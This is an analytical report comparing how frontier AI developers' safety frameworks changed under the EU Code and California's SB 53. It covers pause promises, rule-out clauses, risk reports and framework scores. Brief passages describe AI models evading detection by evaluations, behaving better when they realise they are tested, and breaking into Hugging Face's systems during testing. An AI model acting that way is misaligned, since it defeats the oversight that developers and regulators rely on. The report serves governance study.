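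They could matter in California, where a large developer must follow its own framework. OpenAI's framework calls for a written justification, so releasing a covered model without one would probably break California law. The law would not help much if the justification was bad. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports, but not the justification itself, so outsiders might find it hard to tell whether one was written.

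This is a substantive change from the Preparedness Framework, where the duty to reduce risk begins when a model reaches High. The newer document requires a written reason for every covered model that OpenAI deploys, including one that reaches no new tier. Its scope is narrower, though. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might evade oversight.

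### What OpenAI does when it cannot rule out a threshold

OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. As an example of its safety margins, it reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence that they had. If the developer in the worked example followed this practice, it would apply the safeguards, because its model scored 42% and might later reach 57%.

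However, the sentence only describes what OpenAI has done, "out of an abundance of caution", and OpenAI does not promise to do it again. Next time, OpenAI could apply an "appropriate" margin, reach the opposite conclusion about an equally doubtful result, and still be following its framework. Changing "we have treated" to "we will treat" would turn the sentence into a rule-out commitment that California could enforce.

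According to the next paragraph of the document, OpenAI first runs inexpensive automated tests. A model that does badly on them can be cleared, but one that does well has not necessarily crossed the threshold, since the tests only approximate the real danger. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as expert testing and costly outside evaluations, and makes "a holistic judgment". This is a reasonable way to handle imperfect tests, but it leaves no stated default for the hardest cases, where the automated tests suggest danger and the better evidence is mixed.

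### Tiers without rules, and risks without tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for CBRN weapons. A model at Tier 2 for CBRN risk, for instance, gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The tiers partly rename older thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026 about a forthcoming model, explains that a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes essentially the same ability.

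The new tiers commit OpenAI to less than the Preparedness Framework's levels do. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches Critical must have safeguards in place even during development. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept a risk, but no tier, including Tier 3, requires a particular safeguard or a halt.

OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except for those related to AI that improves itself. A model at Tier 2 for loss of control can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Reassuring test results would therefore be weak evidence that a model is below Tier 2, because a Tier 2 model could produce the same results. To show that a Tier 2 model is safe, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as evidence that its safeguards work even if the model tries to get round them.

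OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU Code requires measurable ones. The unpublished version may have them. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it, particularly against influence operations. A coordinated campaign is easier to spot from the behaviour of many accounts than from one model's answers in a laboratory. But monitoring after release can't provide evidence for a decision that OpenAI has to make before release, unless OpenAI can argue from its experience with earlier models. Google does have a threshold for manipulation, which it also calls exploratory, and its ordinary rules for safeguards and safety cases apply to it.

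| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What if the evidence is inconclusive? | Safeguards apply to models that "reach" a threshold | OpenAI applies a safety margin, and reports having counted doubtful cases as crossings | Substance: somewhat stronger, but no promise to repeat the practice |
| 2. Which releases need a justification? | Risks must be minimized from High upwards | Every covered model that OpenAI deploys | Substance: stronger |
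| 3. Who decides what is acceptable? | OpenAI: "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI: "acceptable levels" | Relabelling |
| 4. Who must be persuaded, and who sees the argument? | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Still people inside OpenAI. The AI Office receives the argument under the Code | Substance: a regulator can read it, but need not agree before release |
| 5. What if the case fails? | No deployment. At Critical, safeguards during development too | No deployment, and a possible fine in California. No separate rule for development | Substance: easier to enforce on release, narrower on development |

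The Preparedness Framework is still in force, so the weaker answers on the right side of the table have not replaced the stronger ones on the left. OpenAI still promises to follow the rule on development, but that rule is not in the document it wrote for California.

### OpenAI's changes since May 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and on 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and would "evolve" the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a text that dates mostly from December 2023.

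Some of the new practices in that post put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI monitors its more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to investigate. They are expected to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine" that it was a false alarm. This is a clearer rule-out clause than anything in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended.

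Six weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI went further in principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company was working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI adopts such a rule, it will have to justify continuing a training run as well as releasing the finished model, which neither of its two frameworks requires.

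OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures are specific and checkable, but the post seems to have left the wording of both frameworks unchanged. As long as OpenAI's strictest rules are in posts and not in the document it designated under SB 53, it can probably relax them without publishing the justification that the law requires for a material change to a framework.

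## Comparing framework versions at Anthropic

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one safety framework that it calls voluntary and another for regulators. It has rewritten the voluntary one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more than once. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models it could not make safe enough. It then replaced that promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors, and began publishing regular reports on the risks of all its public models.

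### The promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic grouped models by AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely following the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. Its models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level they had reached. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

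Anthropic tested a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed for the tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six short of real danger. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the warning proved false, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. Google's first framework was looser, since Google could respond to a warning with extra precautions and carry on.

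In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic rejected the comparison with competitors that Google later adopted. Anthropic wrote that it was not acceptable for its models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were, since that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

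Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened that exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the website of the research organisation GovAI, that this version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore conditional from 2024, although the condition was in a footnote.

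Anthropic also gave up the sixfold margin in version 2.0. Anthropic (2026) lists the places where the company had fallen short of version 1.0, including one set of tests that it had not designed to establish the margin. The company had found that it could not confidently predict such margins. Under the new version, it had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, supported by informal forecasts. The new requirement reflected more accurately what the tests could show, but was harder for an outsider to check.

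### The rule-out clause in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, and did not have to test further if it wasn't. Otherwise, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even if a moderately resourced group improved it. This meant identifying the likely routes to harm, testing for the skills each one needed, and trying as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those skills.

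If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This rule-out wording is clearer than anything in Google's or OpenAI's frameworks. In the same month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model needed them. It said it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start improving them early.

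Version 2.2 also set out what would happen if the ASL-3 safeguards were late. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would not train a model of comparable or greater ability until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

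Version 2.2 used the phrase "affirmative case" for several arguments. Anthropic had to make one to show that a model was far from a threshold, and another to show that its safeguards met the required standard. The one closest to an affirmative safety justification concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them to "acceptable levels". This requirement applied only once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold called AI R&D-4.

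In version 2.2, Anthropic expected the thresholds beyond these to require ASL-4 safeguards, but had not written down what those safeguards were. In version 1.0, it had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, two months before it first released a model with ASL-3 protections.

### A separate document for regulators

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed how it would comply. Anthropic said the new document would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

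The two documents now cover noticeably different risks.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Misuse risks | Cyberattacks and all CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological weapons only |
| Risks from the AI itself | Sabotage and loss of control | Sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research |
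| Levels | Tiers of capability for each category of risk | Capability thresholds, each with a company plan and a recommendation for the industry |

Anthropic's later description of the compliance framework also lists harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers and SB 53 does not. A copy of METR's policy index on Longterm Wiki lists a version of the framework from March 2026, so the framework has changed at least once.

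Anthropic's announcement mentions tiers and an approach to safeguards but gives no condition for releasing a model. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy set required safeguards for its thresholds and had a rule for doubtful cases. If the compliance framework has neither, its tiers are closer to OpenAI's.

The separation mattered two months later, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Because the promise was in the voluntary policy, Anthropic presumably did not have to give the justification that SB 53 requires for a material change to a framework. Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their transparency practices. It did publish the new text with its reasons, but California could not have held it to the old text. SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the designated framework,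 so it probably also applies to reports that Anthropic publishes under the voluntary policy.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Just before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026 it announced that the model had not. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same day, it published a risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

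The report covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It largely leaves out harm that people deliberately use a model to cause. Anthropic argues that the sabotage risk is "very low but not negligible".

This was much like the affirmative case on misalignment that version 2.2 would have required past the threshold. Anthropic had practised writing one in a pilot report in October 2025. It called the pilot a "risk report" because "affirmative case" might imply that it had achieved a specific level of risk set in advance, which it was not claiming. Unlike an affirmative case, a risk report can estimate the risk without concluding that it is acceptable.

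Under version 2.2, doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold was supposed to count against the model. If Anthropic had decided that it could not rule out the threshold, it would have had to make the full affirmative case, and probably would have had to restrict the model if it could not make one. Anthropic ruled out the threshold using evidence it considered too subjective, then voluntarily published an argument about the risk. This gave readers most of the analysis, but the release did not depend on it, and the report came out shortly after the model's launch.

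METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. The tests had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested to METR that there might be more. METR (2026) judged that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis. Its confidence also rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. No developer has such evidence before a release, so METR's agreement in March does not show that the argument was strong enough in February.

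### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement. It no longer contains the AI R&D-4 threshold or the affirmative case that went with it.

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts develop new biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would be an affirmative safety justification, and Anthropic expects it to require security close to RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop even states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation alone. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to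 advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

Anthropic also recommends that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. None of the three instruments gives anyone outside the company that power before a release.

Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of these goals. It had launched unusually ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention.

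Risk Reports are the more important addition. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each one gives Anthropic's estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must still acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Google's framework also includes a comparison with other companies' models, but doesn't require this acknowledgement.

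The first of these reports appeared in February 2026. In April, Anthropic issued a report on a single model and removed some passages from the public version because they might help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive.

### Which halts disappeared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has almost the same rules on halting as version 3.0. These rules are much narrower than those in version 2.2.

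| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a threshold | It treats the model as past the threshold | No rule |
| A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Equivalent interim measures, or withdrawal of the model | A general plan to maintain ASL-3 protections, but no rule for when they are missing |
| The weights of such a model are not secure | Equivalent interim measures, or deletion | No rule |
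| A model in training is as capable as one that needs stronger security | Training pauses until the security is ready | No rule |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead | No separate rule | It delays development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | No separate rule | It delays as needed until it matches them |

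The two new rules leave a large gap. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Neither rule commits Anthropic to delay if one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most and may well be the most likely.

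The new rules also reverse the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed evidence to go ahead without stronger safeguards, whereas now it has to delay only if it has evidence about its competitors, much of which is likely to be secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either rule applies.

Both rules depend on the term "highly capable", which has a very high threshold. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean growing about eighty-one-fold. Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress at its usual pace. AI could therefore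 do a great deal of the company's research before either rule took effect.

In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in other circumstances too. The current text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic was always free to do this, and the new sentence does not require it to.

### Changes since February

Some later updates strengthened oversight. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose every passage it removes from a public report.

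Other changes narrowed the policy. Version 3.0 gave all staff with ordinary clearance the complete Risk Reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if the public version hides something important. Risk Reports also used to cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of public models, but now cover those whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report.

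In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold by significantly helping to create weapons whose damage would be "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace scarce human experts.

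External review is still compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a review can arrive after the decision it concerns. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the risks are acceptable.

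### The five questions before and after

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What if the evidence is inconclusive? | Anthropic treats the model as past the threshold | Anthropic discusses the evidence, with no stated default | Substance: weaker |
| 2. Which releases need a justification? | A capability argument for notably more capable models, and a misalignment case past AI R&D-4 | Regular analysis of all public models and some internal ones | Substance: broader, but less closely tied to release |
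| 3. Who decides what is acceptable? | Anthropic, mainly through required safeguards | Anthropic, by weighing risks against benefits and sometimes considering competitors | Substance: more discretion |
| 4. Who must be persuaded, and who sees the argument? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The public sees key materials | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust if competitors' risks play a major role. The public sees a redacted report | Substance: stronger |
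| 5. What if the case fails? | Stronger safeguards, withdrawal, deletion of weights or a pause in training | A delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Substance: much weaker |

Anthropic now clearly faces weaker consequences if a safety justification fails. Its Risk Reports cover more models and more of the argument than the old capability reports, but it does not publish one with each release. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must analyse that model separately. Analysis of other models can wait for the next regular report, which may be months away. On timing, version 2.2 was closer to requiring an affirmative safety justification for a notably more capable model, even though its argument was mostly about capabilities.

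In the worked example, suppose the 50% threshold marks the ability to help experts develop a new biological weapon, and the developer has ASL-3 protections but nothing stronger. Its model scored 42% and might later reach 57%. Under version 2.2, the developer could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, so it could not release the model until it had stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, the developer could apply its existing protections to more kinds of use, release the model and publish an analysis of the risk. The analysis might conclude that the industry recommendation called for better security than the developer had, which would be useful to know but would not stop the release.

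### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also considered fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for capabilities that nobody had seen.

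Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons, which is that declaring a threshold crossed under the old policy could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, giving the company an incentive not to declare it. That incentive could matter in a borderline case like Opus 4.6, though no published evidence shows that it affected Anthropic's judgement.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon" when they made important decisions. Anthropic can answer that every version allowed for revision and that the promise has included an exception for careless competitors since 2024. That answer is better for people who relied on version 2.2 than for those who relied on version 1.0, in which Anthropic explicitly refused to excuse its own risks by pointing to other companies' models. Even in version 2.2,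 the promise was in the opening summary and the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A broken promise to pause would have drawn public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators, and a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. They expect less effect from a report that calls the risk too high but still defends the release. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

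They became more positive on closer study, particularly because the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. They left open whether the rewrite would do good overall, which they thought would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. The lost promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep a promise in the policy that the company would not follow. Keeping the promise and using the exception when necessary would, they thought, tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

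The temptation is real, and it remains under version 3.0 because Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors. It must explain the comparison and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from the board and the Trust. Anthropic could have added those safeguards to the old exception and kept the promise to pause as the default. It would then have had to show that competitors' behaviour justified continuing, whereas under version 3.0 the evidence has to show that their behaviour justifies a delay.

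Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it. In proposals published in June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic proposed. Supporting such rules does not replace a promise to pause until they exist.

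### What the August 2026 report disclosed

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic used its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model and that it did not plan to release. It was not slowing development overall. Apart from the two rules about competitors, version 3.4 has no risk rating at which Anthropic must stop, so even a rise to "high" would not automatically have required a pause.

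Anthropic also admitted in the report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters are a central part of the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had promised. Whether the gap violated version 2.2 depends partly on what other controls covered the contractors, because that version allowed weaker filters for trusted users if other measures gave equivalent assurance.

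thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but after this one conceded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this had been a mistake, because Anthropic was revealing "rather alarming" information that it did not have to disclose. About nine of the eleven months without filters fell under version 2.2. Its stricter rules on safeguards did not prevent the gap, and the public learned of it from a kind of report that version 2.2 did not require.

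## Separating the effect of regulation from other causes

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened some parts of their frameworks and weakened others while the Code and SB 53 were coming into force. Whether a rule caused any of these changes depends on what the company would have written without it, which nobody can observe. Four kinds of evidence can narrow the answer: when the company made the change, whether it used phrases from the rule, what reasons it gave, and whether companies less exposed to the rule made the same change.

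Differences between the rules also help separate their effects. The Code, unlike SB 53, requires companies to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation. SB 53 requires large developers to explain redactions in what they publish and to send state officials summaries of the risks from internal use. A change that matches only one rule is better evidence of that rule's effect than a change that both rules, or ordinary caution, might have produced.

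### Timing

Several companies published new documents just before a legal deadline, so the rules very probably determined when they wrote them. Anthropic released its compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI released its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 30 December, days before SB 53 took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office could start enforcing the EU rules. OpenAI's document for regulators came out at the end of May.

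It is harder to tell whether the rules also changed the content of developers' frameworks. xAI is the most useful case because it revised its framework for California and then for Europe. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, xAI had two numerical limits in August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure.

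When xAI rewrote its framework for SB 53 in December, it quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote and kept both limits. The rewrite therefore changed little about how the framework governs release decisions.

In June 2026, xAI changed its rule and will now proceed with a model only if the systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable", with a safety margin included. This changes the answer to the first question of the reading test, because doubt about the risks is now a reason not to release a model. But the section on accepting risk no longer contains any numbers. The old limits were lax, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed, but an outsider could have checked them.

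In 2025, however, Stelling and colleagues took points off two companies for making their commitments vaguer just after signing the Code's safety chapter. The companies had revised their frameworks during the study, xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. In February, xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August it had dropped the promise about testing and wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement. Signing the Code evidently did not make companies' public promises firmer straight away, and they had little reason to hurry because enforcement was still a year off.

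### Shared wording, and who copied whom

xAI's June 2026 framework is the clearest case of borrowing from a rule. xAI cites the Code in its footnotes and uses the phrase "making available on the market", which comes from European product law. It also analyses each risk in the Code's five steps: gathering information that does not depend on the model, evaluating the model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the model after release. An American developer would be unlikely to arrive at all of this independently.

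Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, which has the same title as OpenAI's later document, shows a smaller trace of regulation. Microsoft tests a model again if it has fine-tuned it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure for another company's model, the cutoff is a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

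Borrowing regulatory language can also make a framework less specific. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed the evidence it would monitor after release, including incidents of misuse and continued tests of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues record that version 3.0, which came two months after the final Code, replaced this list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The phrase is standard in EU regulation, but it gives outsiders less to check.

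Most shared phrases reveal much less about cause, because wording also passed from the companies' frameworks into the law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) found that the published frameworks already used slight variations on one threshold for biological risk, which was whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. The final Code, with its compulsory capability tiers, appeared two months later.

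The developers also helped write the Code. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given shortly after the Code was finished, Campos (2025) said that all the Western frontier developers were involved in the drafting, which included more than ten workshops with model providers. Campos founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risk. He did not expect the part on accepting risk to change much, because it mostly generalized what companies were already doing. The main additions he saw were requirements that thresholds be measurable and that companies not deploy models whose risk is unacceptable. OpenAI had tied release to the risk remaining after safeguards as early as 2023, so its use of "residual risk" in 2026 may not have come from the Code.

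American state laws have a similar history. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 with the EU AI Act and voluntary company frameworks. It finds that the most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Checking whether companies do what SB 53 requires is therefore an unreliable way to measure its effect. If a law requires what companies already do, they will comply from the first day and the law will appear to have worked.

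Phrases can also spread in other ways. Companies can copy from METR's template framework, which is in the public domain. METR based it mainly on the Code, but also on its own comparison of company frameworks, so a sentence copied from the template may come from the Code or from a competitor's framework. Companies and regulators have both drawn on older industries as well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers drew on nuclear energy, finance and national security, and Campos describes the Code as an adaptation of traditional risk management. "Residual risk" and "risk acceptance" are ordinary terms in that field, so companies and regulators could have adopted them separately.

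A law that copies industry can still have an effect. If the Code turns the practice of the most careful developers into a general requirement, it may change little at those companies and a lot at the others. Campos expected this. He complained that each company had picked a few good practices and that none was best on everything, and he guessed that companies would have to meet roughly 75% of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. xAI fits the prediction fairly well. The Future of Life Institute found that in August 2025 xAI did not define how it reached deployment decisions, and that it argued a model's benefits might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Ten months later, xAI had a rule that made release depend on the risks being acceptable.

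### The reasons companies give

Companies often cite a rule when they explain why they have a framework or what it covers. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it called publication one of SB 53's "key requirements". Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* refers to the company's endorsement of the Seoul commitments. Microsoft also traces its framework to those commitments, and now screens any model covered by the EU AI Act, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act for early signs of dangerous capabilities.

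Developers usually give reasons other than regulation when they change their conditions for release or a pause. Anthropic pointed to less careful competitors when it dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI pointed to its models' cyber capabilities when it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Meta announced its own revision in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), where it explained that advanced models need a more advanced approach to safety. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* opened by citing the Seoul commitments, but the corresponding passage in the 2026 version does not mention them.

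Neither kind of explanation is strong evidence. Companies have a reason to credit the law if they want to reassure regulators, and to say they would have acted anyway if they want to appear responsible. They may also leave out practical reasons. Campos gives the example of Anthropic, which narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 so that it no longer covered threats from insiders. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed. Campos noted that the change came about ten days before the release of Claude Opus 4 and suspected that the company was not ready to meet the old standard. He had no direct evidence of this, but a launch date can influence a framework as much as a legal deadline can.

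### How twelve frameworks scored

The study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI is the fullest comparison of companies. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Wording such as "we may consider" earned fewer points than a firm promise. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

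The table also shows which companies signed the Code's safety chapter. The last column covers how companies define acceptable risk and connect it to thresholds and safeguards.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | No | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | No | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 21% |
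| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 21% |
| Nvidia | No | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | 5% |

Signatories of the Code averaged 21% overall and the other companies about 16%. This gap is almost no evidence of the Code's effect, because it comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both wrote the framework versions in the study before the Code was final. Without those two companies, the signatories also average 16%. The gap may exist because companies with more detailed frameworks were more ready to sign.

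Companies also scored very poorly on defining how much risk they will accept, which matters most for showing that a model is safe. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the other nine below 10%. No company stated its limit as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. None of the twelve showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its limit. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50% on that criterion because it explained why some capabilities called for a particular level of security.

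The study is a limited measure of regulation's effect. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. A company could also get full marks for having a threshold even if it was far too high. Rankings depend heavily on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a project that considered more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores are most useful as a baseline for applying the same criteria to the 2026 frameworks and seeing which companies have improved since the rules took effect.

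Companies could improve a lot by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%.

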